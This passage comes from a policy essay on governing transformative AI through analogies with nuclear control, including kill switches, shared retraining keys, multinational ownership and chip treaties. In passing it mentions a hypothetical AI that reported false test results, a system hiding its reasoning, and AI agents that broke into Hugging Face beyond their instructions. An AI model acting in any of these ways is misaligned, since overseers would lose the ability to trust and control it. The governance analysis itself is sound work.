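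A golden share or a licence would be much cheaper than buying the companies and would leave the researchers where they are. But the government could veto only the decisions it knew about. The company's engineers would still hold the weights and could retrain a system between inspections. To have real authority, a regulator would need its own experts inside the company, with access to the training process and the right to stop it. The private-ownership objection is therefore strong against nationalisation but fairly weak against licensing, provided the licensing body has this access.

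### Atomic secrecy law and AI models

The government may already have some power over AI through the current Atomic Energy Act, which keeps the "born secret" rule of 1946. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University conclude that the law could cover a chatbot's explanation of how to build a nuclear bomb, even if the model had assembled the explanation from public sources. The judge in the *Progressive* case of 1979 accepted a similar argument, that a new combination of known facts could be dangerous.

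How far the law reaches would depend on how a company releases its model. Suppose a model trained on published physics papers becomes able to work out a secret detail of bomb design. If customers can use it only through the company's website, the company can filter out dangerous answers, and perhaps only an answer that gets past the filter would be secret. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and remove the safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies. Zhang and Henderson think that the weights themselves, or the part of them that contains the nuclear information, might then be secret from the moment of training.

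The Energy Secretary could demand information from the developer, and the Attorney General could ask a court to block a release. A prosecutor would also have to show that the developer intended to harm the United States or had reason to believe the information would be used to do so. The judge in the *Progressive* case seemed to infer the second from how dangerous the article was. Zhang and Henderson point out that a developer's public warnings about its own models could make this easier to prove. This gives companies a perverse incentive to keep quiet about risks they have noticed.

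These conclusions are plausible but untested. The *Progressive* decision came from one district judge and does not bind other courts. The magazine appealed, but the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled. The law also covers only nuclear information. It would not apply to a model that could break into banks or design a virus, so it can't serve as a general basis for state authority over AI.

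Companies might need the government's help because they can't easily check a model for secrets they aren't allowed to know. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and offer a proper testing process, especially for smaller developers without contacts in Washington. They also suggest that federal law may override state rules on the same risks, such as part of a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for mass deaths from nuclear and other weapons. But they end by wondering whether restricting information is the right approach at all. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. If an AI model can soon do the same for anyone, it may be more useful to guard the uranium and plutonium.

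### Critics and allies shut out

Congress could go further and create a category like Restricted Data for AI, making the weights and training methods of advanced systems secret from the start. The objection is that this would silence the people best able to find mistakes. A university researcher who discovered that a government system was hiding its reasoning might need the commission's permission to warn anyone, and the commission might withhold it to avoid embarrassment. The atomic scientists raised this problem in 1945, and the final Act did little to solve it.

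Secrecy would also shut out allies, as it did in 1946, when the Act cut off Britain and Canada. This could easily happen again. The June directive made no exception for citizens of friendly countries, so a British or Canadian engineer at Anthropic lost access to the company's own models along with everybody else.

Supporters of state authority could reply that the government can keep weights secret without hiding everything else. This argument is stronger for weights than it was for bomb designs. Scientists in another country could work out how a bomb functions from general physics, but nobody can derive a particular model's weights from theory. A rival would have to steal them or pay to train its own model. The commission could therefore guard the weights closely and still publish its test results, failures and most of its safety research, but it might not. The AEC also had a legal instruction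 to encourage open research, but its officials faced penalties only for releasing too much.

### The President's power over a state system

The 1946 Act kept generals off the commission but did much less to restrain the President. He appointed the commissioners, decided their disputes with the armed forces and overruled most of them on the hydrogen bomb. His power was tolerable partly because an atomic bomb is of little use to a leader who wants to seize power in his own country. He can't use one to watch his opponents, staff a loyal police force or run the ministries after officials resign, but transformative AI could do much of that work.

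A president who orders soldiers to close Congress needs thousands of people to obey, and many of them may refuse. If AI systems had replaced those people, and designers had made the President personally the systems' principal, the refusals would disappear. A perfectly corrigible system would serve this purpose best, so no malfunction would be needed.

Ackerman and others who distrust the companies can answer that a private owner might do the same with less scrutiny. A chief executive faces no election, and Congress has no automatic right to see a company's papers. But a company has no army or courts of its own, and the government can prosecute its managers. Putting AI under the state would give the same people control of both AI and the armed forces, and would remove an outside body with the power to stop them.

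A better answer is to make an institution the principal instead of a person. A law could require four out of five commissioners to approve any retraining of a system, and engineers could build the system to reject a retraining order with fewer approvals and to send a record of every order to a committee of Congress. The 1946 Act went part of the way by creating a five-member commission, limiting the dismissal of its members and requiring it to keep the Joint Committee informed. The weak point is again retraining, because anyone who can retrain the system without others' approval can remove the other safeguards. Control over retraining would therefore have to be shared more widely than any other power, and the commissioners would need real protection from dismissal, which presidents have long resisted.

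The Super Intelligence Force has none of these features. Trump created it without an act of Congress, and it answers to him and his chief of staff. No law gives its members fixed terms in that role or requires them to keep a committee of Congress informed about its work. In September, according to Common Dreams, Trump said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. The senators who wrote the 1946 Act did not rely on the president alone, even though most of them trusted him. Doing so is much riskier with a technology that could carry out a president's orders by itself.

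## The case for a multinational authority over transformative AI

A U.S. commission would answer only to Americans, even if no president could dominate it. Supporters of multinational authority think no single country should have the final say over transformative AI. A system that escaped control could harm people everywhere, and a government that alone controlled the technology could dominate other countries.

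Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, also argues that a group of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy. One reason is that each member will fear the others and demand checks on them. Another is that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random. But the second reason applies only if the group follows its median member. Forethought would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, so the American leader would decide ordinary questions.

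Supporters agree much less about what countries should share, which could be anything from a single laboratory to nothing more than a ban.

### One laboratory for the world

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) revive the Acheson–Lilienthal plan under the name International Monopoly. One international body would hold the chips and expertise needed to build transformative AI, and countries that followed its rules would share the benefits.

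Their main argument is that a monopoly needs less intrusive inspection. If only the joint body may own very large data centres, inspectors just have to find any others, whereas if several governments may run them but train only approved systems, inspectors have to find out what each training run is for. The argument about the secret uranium mine is the same, with ore in place of advanced chips. The body would control the supply of those chips and could keep its training methods secret, while countries continued to do much of the programming and data analysis.

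AI may suit a monopoly better than atomic energy did. If each new generation of systems costs more than the last, a body funded by several rich countries could get so far ahead that nobody else would try to compete. But that lead wouldn't help if a much weaker system could design a biological weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that the world would then need wider monitoring as well. They think a club of leading powers that keeps the technology from everyone else is more feasible, but that it is too early to know which approach would work best.

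As a way to share decisions, Emery-Xu and colleagues point to research on training runs that cannot start without digital keys from several countries. Each major power would then have a veto over new systems. Baruch had attacked a more dangerous kind of veto, which let a country block its own punishment. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest building the body's data centres where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons if the body or its host broke the agreement.

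Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a stricter monopoly, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Only MAGIC could lawfully train advanced AI. Elsewhere, governments would make cloud companies refuse any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Countries that broke the rule or refused to join would lose access to AI chips and to the designs and machines for making them.

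MAGIC's researchers would first try to build systems that were as capable as existing models and that they could prove safe. They would build more capable ones only if they succeeded. They would work under background checks, "lifestyle monitoring" and secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences, much as the atomic scientists had. Members would share the results, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries.

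*Taking control* (2023) says MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. But Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule, so readers cannot tell who would oversee it. They would also put the work at one secure site, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, whereas the 1946 consultants proposed spreading plants among several countries to discourage seizure. Hausenloy and colleagues would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, but mainly because varied research might make faster progress.

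Their limit on training compute shows how hard it is to set one that lasts. They expected to lower it as programmers learned to do more with less compute. Just over two years later, Forethought proposed a limit of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher.

### A ban enforced by governments

Andrea Miotti and two co-authors wrote the MAGIC proposal, which explicitly aimed to manage advanced AI carefully rather than prohibit it absolutely. By June 2026, he was arguing in Persuasion that an international ban on superintelligence was the only solution, because research on controlling AI had fallen so far behind research on making it more capable.

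Under his ban, companies would keep their chips and existing models. Each government would stop anyone from building superintelligence on its own territory, and the members would act together against outsiders who tried, using export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation.

Like Gromyko, Miotti wants a ban that each government enforces at home, but he would also have governments verify one another's compliance. His ban avoids the dispute over who disarms first, because nobody has superintelligence yet. In 2025, researchers who drafted a full treaty for delaying superintelligence conceded that the United States would lose its lead and that inspections might expose sensitive information. They also conceded that the treaty opened some routes to authoritarian rule, but they thought a race would be worse.

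The penalties are the weakest part of Miotti's proposal. A chip embargo might stop a small country, but it would hardly deter the United States, where one company designs most of the best chips. The 1946 consultants would also have objected that companies could still lawfully run huge data centres, so a developer close to the legal limit could claim to be building something permitted.

*Cold War to Code War* (2024), published by Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, blamed the Baruch Plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. It sensibly recommended building trust first, through audits and shared technical standards. But it also described the loss of sovereignty in arms control as "largely symbolic", whereas under the Baruch Plan the Soviet government would have lost control over its uranium and part of its electricity supply.

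### Many companies and no secrets

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, takes the opposite approach to MAGIC. It recommends that dozens of companies in several countries catch up with today's leaders and then advance slowly together. It presents this recommendation, called Plan A, as a story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) reports that, in the story, the countries use the delay to learn how to make AI do what people intend and to spread the power it brings.

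Companies would own the models, governments could see how everyone used large amounts of compute, and all AI research would be public. This arrangement owes more to Bohr, who wanted a world without atomic secrets, than to the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that such openness suits AI, because one malicious person might do enormous damage with a published discovery.

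In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic wanted Chinese and American officials and researchers to work inside each other's laboratories and keep advanced research secret. Another participant replied that both governments would then know about any breakthrough and could secretly use it. Publishing all research would at least warn the rest of the world, but it would also give everyone the breakthrough.

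In Plan A, a Consortium of countries bans any training practice that a majority considers unsafe, with each country weighted by its bargaining power. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want a ban because safety tests assume that a model will not change after its release, but Chinese regulators see no problem. The two presidents settle the matter in a phone call in which they "bargain and threaten" and "yell at each other."

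*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the scenario, objects that this is hardly a procedure. Countries normally sign agreements to limit what they can bargain over and how. Governments about to make their economies vulnerable to each other would want to know how they could settle a dispute without destroying anything. A co-author of the scenario replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present race. That may be true, but a procedure will be hard to agree on because, as the review points out, any tiebreaker acceptable to the United States would probably be unacceptable to China, and vice versa.

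### Seizing plants and destroying data centres

Plan A also changes what happens when an agreement collapses. Under the 1946 plan, rivals could answer a seizure by taking over the ADA plants on their own soil. Plan A instead puts each side's newest computers within the other's reach. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Chinese data centres would go to Canada and American ones to Mongolia, just across China's northern border. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American computers, and the United States could then destroy the Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

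Both arrangements try to remove the advantage of cheating. The consultants could let a cheating country keep the plants it seized because turning them into a useful number of bombs would take about a year. A seized data centre could start work for its new owner almost immediately, so spreading data centres in the same way would give other countries much less warning, which is a good reason to prefer destruction. Destruction would also leave the world with less compute, whereas a breakdown of the consultants' plan would have left several countries close to having a bomb.

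But the threat could easily go wrong. Friedman points out that nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first strike, while exposed data centres would tempt each side to strike early or on a false alarm. The critical review of *AI 2040* adds that radar can detect missiles in flight, but governments would have to rely on experts who disagree to judge whether an AI project is dangerous. A country that depended less on AI might gain from destroying everyone's compute.

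Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe similar deterrence without a treaty, in which countries sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI. If governments would do this anyway, Plan A would mainly spread an existing danger more evenly and make it easier to see.

### Two ways to start an organisation

Guerreschi (2025), who coordinates the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, is more concerned with who writes the treaty. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* proposes a global federal organisation, designed by an assembly modelled on the American Constitutional Convention of 1787. The United States, China and other powerful countries would have more say in the assembly and a larger share of the benefits. The assembly would still have to settle who owned the compute and how to punish a breach.

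In 1946 the United States wrote the plan for international control of atomic energy and asked other countries to accept it, so joint drafting would be an improvement. But the Constitutional Convention of 1787 is not a very encouraging model, because its delegates came from states that already shared a Congress and had recently fought a war on the same side.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines an organisation that countries did create. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own a global system of communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the first agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent.

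On fourteen important matters, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent, which meant at least some of the Europeans. On some of these matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after sixty days without agreement, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. A second agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent.

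The United States accepted these limits when it had a large technical lead and little pressure from its allies, which shows that a leading country will sometimes share authority. But Intelsat was mainly commercial, and the armed forces set up their own satellite systems. The American government also kept the negotiations out of the UN, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them. Intelsat is therefore a better guide to sharing authority with allies than to reaching agreement with a rival, which Baruch failed to do.

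Forethought's 2026 proposal adapts this approach to AI. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would hire companies to develop AI and would own the resulting models. Other countries, including China, could buy a stake. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would get cheap access and a share of the profits, while any that refused to stop would lose all trade related to AI.

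| Proposal | Who owns the compute and weights | Who decides | What happens on a breach | Relation to 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Monopoly | The joint body | Member countries, perhaps with a key each | A major power can destroy the exposed site. | It revives the ADA's control of an essential input. |
| MAGIC | The consortium | The proposal gives no voting rule. | The violator loses access to AI chips. | It copies the monopoly but puts it on one site. |
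| Ban on superintelligence | Companies keep what they have. | Each government, under a treaty | Members use sanctions and export controls. | It adds checks to a ban like Gromyko's. |
| Plan A | Companies in many countries | A Consortium, according to bargaining power | Each side can destroy the other's compute. | It replaces the balance of plants with hostages. |
| Baruch Plan for AI | The assembly would settle this. | A federal body | The assembly would settle this. | It replaces an American draft with a joint one. |
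| Intelsat for AGI | The project | Members, with 52 per cent of votes for the United States | The violator loses AI trade, and founders can shut data centres down. | It begins with allies instead of the main rival. |

### When the owners disagree

Forethought's rules are detailed enough to test on a particular dispute. Suppose the project owns the chip-designing system that reported false test results. Japan and Britain want to shut the system down, but the United States wants to keep it running during the investigation because a rival is catching up.

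The eight founders other than the United States together hold 15 per cent of the shares. Another 10 per cent is for countries in good standing, and outside countries and companies can buy the remaining 23 per cent, although companies get no vote. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include shutting a model down, so the United States could keep a model running with its own votes alone.

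Adding shutdown to the list would not help, because the other countries have at most 48 per cent of the votes and could not reach two-thirds without the United States. Requiring a large majority favours the status quo, so a faulty system would keep running if the vote fell short.

The two-thirds rule might not restrain the United States either. If only countries' shares count and nobody has yet bought any of the 23 per cent, the United States has 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. It would then need only the agreement of five other founders, and Forethought's draft treaty omits that requirement.

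Forethought proposes a better safeguard outside the voting rules. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to "kill switches" in the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six founders would have to agree to unlock them. If any founder can use the switches alone, Japan could stop the system even if the United States objected. But one government could also stop it for a reason unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute.

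An example with invented numbers shows how many of the nine members should have to agree to stop the system. Suppose each member has a 5 per cent chance in any year of wanting to stop it for a bad reason, and would recognise a true emergency half the time.

| Members needed to stop the system | Chance of a needless stop in a year | Chance of a stop in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99.8% |
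| 3 | 0.8% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 50% |

Requiring three members to agree to a stop prevents nearly all the needless stops and keeps most of the protection, while requiring a majority gives up far too much of that protection. The calculation assumes that members judge independently, but allies share intelligence and often follow one another, so the true figures would be less favourable.

Designers could build the system to stop when any three founders order it to, using digital keys that prove who sent the order. It would restart or accept retraining only when six agreed. The system's principal would be the founders acting under this rule, and an order from the American president alone would have no effect. If the founders could not agree on a correction, the system would stay off. This could be expensive, but it would be much safer than running a faulty system while they argued. The founders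 would have to adopt the rule before training began, because any country that benefited from the finished system would have a reason to oppose a new way of stopping it.

### A monopoly above the states

A joint body could escape control even if its members agreed on good rules. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that it might seize power, or that a few countries might capture it and exclude the rest. Advocates of a monopoly hope the body would lack the physical means to rule, just as an international scientific agency would have no way to deliver a nuclear warhead. This is weak reassurance because AI agents can do harm without military force, as they did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

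Plan A avoids a single owner, but governments could watch nearly everything people did with AI. According to the critical review, only the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could serve customers worldwide with a firm promise to keep no record of their conversations, while the equivalent of up to 100 billion could run without that promise. A co-author of the plan replied that it would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse without the plan. Another commenter thought that any governments able to carry out Plan A could just as easily do so without the privacy protections. A treaty between those governments would not prevent this, so citizens would have to rely on their own courts and legislatures to protect their privacy.

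*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes avoiding a joint monopoly by leaving AI with companies and encouraging people around the world to buy shares in them. Bostrom describes this as close to the present arrangement. It would spread profits more widely, but the richest people and countries would still have the most influence.

### The leader's instrument

China could buy a stake in Forethought's proposed project but never outvote the United States, so it could object as the Soviet Union did to the Atomic Development Authority. Forethought answers that the United States would not join on terms less favorable to itself, and that the likely alternative is an American project in which no other country has a vote. The proposal also includes a promise to compliant countries that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

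This should persuade countries such as Canada that are unlikely to build such a system themselves. It is less persuasive for China, which might build one, because a promise from an organisation with an American majority is only a little more reliable than a promise from the American government.

Giving the United States and China equal keys would be fairer. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the two rivals would more readily give each other a key to a third party's computers than to their own. Either country could then halt joint work, and neither would need to trust a majority.

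### Seizure by the host

A country that hosts a joint system might take it over. Half of the compute in Forethought's project would be in the United States, and Forethought intends the kill switches and divided weights to guard against an American seizure. But a running system needs its weights in a usable form inside the data centre, so dividing the encrypted copies protects them much less once the system is in operation. American forces might capture a site and copy the weights before another founder could use a kill switch.

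A neutral host such as Singapore would have less reason to seize the system, but it could not defend the site against a great power. Destroying the site after it was seized would help only if the captor had not already sent the weights elsewhere, which it could do much faster than a government could move a seized uranium plant.

Stolen weights are of limited use without enough chips to run and improve them. Forethought chose the founding countries partly for this reason. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan, South Korea and Germany are also essential to the supply chain. If these countries cut off supplies after the United States seized the system, it could run the system but would struggle to expand it. The founders would have something like the balance that the 1946 consultants hoped to create by spreading atomic plants among nations. Forethought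 concedes that they would lose this leverage if the United States built its own chip industry or already owned enough chips.

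## The case for narrower agreements and against the atomic comparison

Governments eventually slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without placing any mines or reactors under common ownership. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 and opened the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) for signature in 1968. Some people who accept the comparison between AI and atomic energy think these later arrangements are a better model than the plans of 1946. People who reject the comparison think AI is too different from atomic energy for any of this history to be a safe guide.

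### Inspection without common ownership

The IAEA came out of Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 initiative to spread civilian atomic technology. It helps countries use atomic energy and inspects their plants to check that they are not diverting material to weapons. Its powers grew slowly. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, its first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The agency did not agree on its model for fuller inspections until the early 1970s.

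The NPT divided its members into two groups. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any and to admit IAEA inspectors, but kept the right to civilian atomic energy. Members also agreed not to supply countries in the second group with fissile material, or the equipment to make it, unless the IAEA could inspect how they used it.

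A member can therefore own a uranium mine, a separation plant and a plutonium reactor if it declares them. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had rejected this arrangement, and North Korea later did what they feared. It joined the treaty in 1985, expelled the inspectors in 2002, withdrew the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty did not settle Baruch's question about punishment either, because the IAEA can only report a violator to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a penalty.

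Even so, the record is better than many people expected in the 1960s. President Kennedy thought that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. In a RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) counts ten that have ever had it, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. The treaty is only part of the reason. West Germany and Japan, for example, had less need of a bomb because America protected them. Atoms for Peace probably helped some countries towards one. But the consultants seem to have been too pessimistic about inspecting plants that countries own themselves.

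Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Hatz summarises, argue that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. Neither had to give up a weapon to sign, so they avoided the dispute over who should go first. The treaty also did little to limit competition between them, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s.

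A similar treaty for AI might keep dangerous systems away from smaller countries and criminal groups while leaving the leading countries free to race each other. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that these countries will agree even to that until they share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would be. This is a serious obstacle. By 1968 each superpower knew roughly what the other's missiles could do to it, but no government can be as sure what a rival's lead in AI would make possible.

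### An agency and a chip treaty for AI

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes AI counterparts of both institutions. Each country would first regulate its own developers, who would have to assess the risks of a large training run before starting it and submit the finished model for testing. An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards and check that countries followed them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed the checks.

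Suppose a small, rich country invited developers to train powerful systems there without any testing. Under a supply agreement, it could keep its existing data centres but would receive no new chips, and within a few years its developers would fall behind. In this respect chips suit such an agreement better than uranium does, because uranium does not go out of date.

Advanced AI chips also depend on fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does. According to Belfield, each type of equipment that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. He and several co-authors estimate that the controls would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so they would not affect most buyers of electronics.

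The proposal differs most from the NPT over China. Both superpowers sponsored the NPT, but Belfield expects his agency to consist of American allies, because of hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to American chip controls and fears of Chinese espionage. Without China, the Secure Chips Agreement would look much more like a Western embargo than the NPT. Belfield replies that the existing controls cut China off, whereas his agreement would let it buy chips again if it met the standards. He also concedes that countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent a system that allows advanced AI to some countries and denies it to others, as many have resented the NPT.

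Part of the proposal is out of date. Belfield wrote in September 2024, when an order by President Biden required American developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked it soon after taking office in January 2025. The United States, the leading country in AI, has replaced it only with the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, so it has few binding federal rules for an agency to harmonise. Belfield also assumes that the best systems will keep needing more and more chips, and accepts that his case would be much weaker if they didn't.

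### Nuclear technology and three alternatives

Vermeer compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that the right precedent depends on how AI develops, mainly on how dangerous it is, how much it costs to build, and whether it needs physical equipment that governments can track.

| Technology | Who controlled it and how | Result | When it might be a guide for AI |
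|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Governments, through treaties and inspection | The bomb spread more slowly than many feared. | AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that governments can track. |
| The internet | Open technical groups, after the American government had paid for the early work | It grew quickly, but governments lost some control. | AI poses little danger. |
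| Encryption | The American government, through limits on exports | Determined users got it anyway, and the limits weakened security. | AI is dangerous but cheap. The example is a warning. |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists, through a voluntary pause and then agreed rules | The pause held in the 1970s, but a scientist broke later rules in 2018. | AI is dangerous but cheap. |

Encryption is the most worrying example for anyone who wants to restrict AI. In the 1970s the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop the government from funding academic research on codes. It failed, but in 1979 it began talks with universities, which came to accept some national security review. That agreement broke down as banks, shops and hospitals came to need strong encryption. The government still treated encryption as a munition and restricted its export, and American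 software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. In 1996 a report by the National Academies found that wider use would do more good than harm, and most of the restrictions disappeared within a few years. But engineers had built deliberately weak versions into common standards to meet the export rules, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security flaws connected with this practice.

The genetic engineers did better at first. In the early 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms worried that they might create microbes that cause cancer. They stopped some experiments, and in 1975 about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming them. Vermeer thinks this worked because the group was small and was addressing a narrow question about safety. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies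 whose embryos he had edited in breach of Chinese regulations. By then the field was larger, there was more money in it, and people disagreed about ethics as well as safety. AI today looks more like the field in 2018. When prominent researchers and executives signed a call for a pause in 2023, many of the signatories ignored it.

Vermeer's scheme is sensible, but a single AI model can move from one row of the table to another. The most capable models are very expensive to train, which makes the nuclear precedent useful. Once someone publishes or steals the weights, other people can run the model for a tiny fraction of that cost, and governments face a problem closer to controlling encryption. An agreement on chips would therefore be much more useful before training than afterwards.

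### The objections to the comparison

Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, argues that the atomic comparison has obvious limits. Atomic energy depends on a few well-defined techniques and on materials found in particular places, while "AI" is a loose name for methods with a huge range of uses. He also expects that AI weapons, unlike atomic bombs, will not be expensive to build or hard to hide.

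Chesterman's political objection is harder to answer. He thinks governments have "no appetite" for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. The UN Secretary-General liked the idea of an AI agency in 2023, but member states did not mention one in the Global Digital Compact they adopted in 2024. They requested only a proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's own work. International organisations are also poorly suited to dealing directly with companies, which own most advanced AI. In its first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, the General Assembly only encouraged companies to obey the law. Chesterman had himself argued for an international AI agency in 2021 and later worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, so his objection did not come from hostility to the idea.

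Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept in *AI and the A-bomb* that both technologies are dangerous and need scarce physical inputs, but they think the differences matter more. A country can run a civilian reactor without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can watch for those two activities. AI has no such clear line between civilian and dangerous uses, because a system that helps chemists find new medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

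This is a good argument, but the line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less natural than Klyman and Piliero suggest. The same kind of plant can enrich uranium for a power station or, with more work, for a bomb, and France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for civilian use. The division exists partly because many countries have agreed to buy reactor fuel instead of making it. Governments could also draw an artificial line for AI, for example by limiting the size of training runs, although such a line would restrict some harmless systems and allow some dangerous ones.

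Klyman and Piliero also point out that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. Several writers in Hatz's review think this is one reason governments agree less about the dangers of AI than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. The history of 1946 suggests that a disaster helps to start negotiations more than it helps to finish them. The UN set up its atomic commission within six months of Hiroshima, and its members already agreed that the bomb was terrible, but the talks failed.

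Klyman and Piliero want governments to agree on how they will behave, rather than copy nuclear controls. They cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for American and Soviet warships operating near each other. It did not restrict the ships themselves, so new designs did not make it obsolete. A similar agreement could require countries to warn one another about dangerous AI incidents or the start of a large training run. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is another model, because it makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

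Rivals can sign such agreements without giving up anything important, which makes the agreements easier to reach but limits what they can achieve. Another of Klyman and Piliero's examples is the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal trade secrets by hacking. Within about three years, American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect a patchwork of this kind. They think the search for one IAEA-like body has already faded, and that separate organisations will study AI, set standards, share its benefits and deal with military risks. Each could have different members, so China might join the scientific body but stay out of a security group. The disadvantage is that governments could choose whichever body suited them, and some problems might fall outside all of them.

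### Whether the danger is overstated

Some critics go further and reject the fear that makes the atomic comparison attractive. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, answers Andrea Miotti's call for an international ban on superintelligence. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity on which a machine can overtake people, that self-improvement always reaches a limit, and that computers have no goals except those people give them. He also thinks a ban could not work, because nobody has a test that separates superintelligence from today's systems, and a large data centre might be streaming films rather than running AI. Kaplan wants governments to regulate how people use AI instead.

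Kaplan's practical objections to a ban are stronger than his reasons for calm. Improvement has a limit, but that limit may be far above human ability. He sees the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that AI has no will of its own, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards and ordered the system to attempt advanced attacks, and the system then reported its results. But nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face. A system with no will of its own can still do serious damage while pursuing a goal people gave it, and someone then needs the power to stop it.

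Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, is less relaxed. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he thinks the leading companies have no idea how to build superintelligence and are many major discoveries away from it. He expects more reckless experiments like the one that led to the break-in, with "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and wants outsiders to intervene.

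A reader of Newport's post replied that recent progress makes such a distance hard to believe. The reader said that early in 2026 the best models could not score above 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that does not depend on language, and that by September they had completely solved it. Such a score is a good reason not to base policy on the assumption that superintelligence is far away, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is close.

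If Kaplan and Newport are right, an international monopoly would be an expensive way to address a danger that may never arise, and national regulation would deal with most of the harm. Neither thinks AI companies should go unregulated.

### What a poor match can still teach

Hatz's review offers the best general reply to people who reject the comparison. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for works in English that mainly concern AI and draw on nuclear history or theory. She also followed up their references, and kept 43 works that made recommendations about AI. They fall into four groups: early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. The last group draws on nuclear regulators and accident reporting, and has little to do with 1946.

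Hatz finds that these works use nuclear history in three ways that don't require it to closely resemble AI. They borrow concepts from it, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the idea of mutual destruction to AI. They also draw warnings from it, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's point that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, so a developer should not delay safety research in the hope that secrecy will preserve its lead. Finally, they use it to widen the range of options that people are willing to discuss, such as international ownership.

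Her method can't show that the comparison does more good than harm. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case, which made her less likely to include writers who thought the nuclear cases weren't worth studying. A comparison can also mislead people even as it gives them ideas. Officials who think of chips as uranium may pay too little attention to model weights, which anyone can copy.

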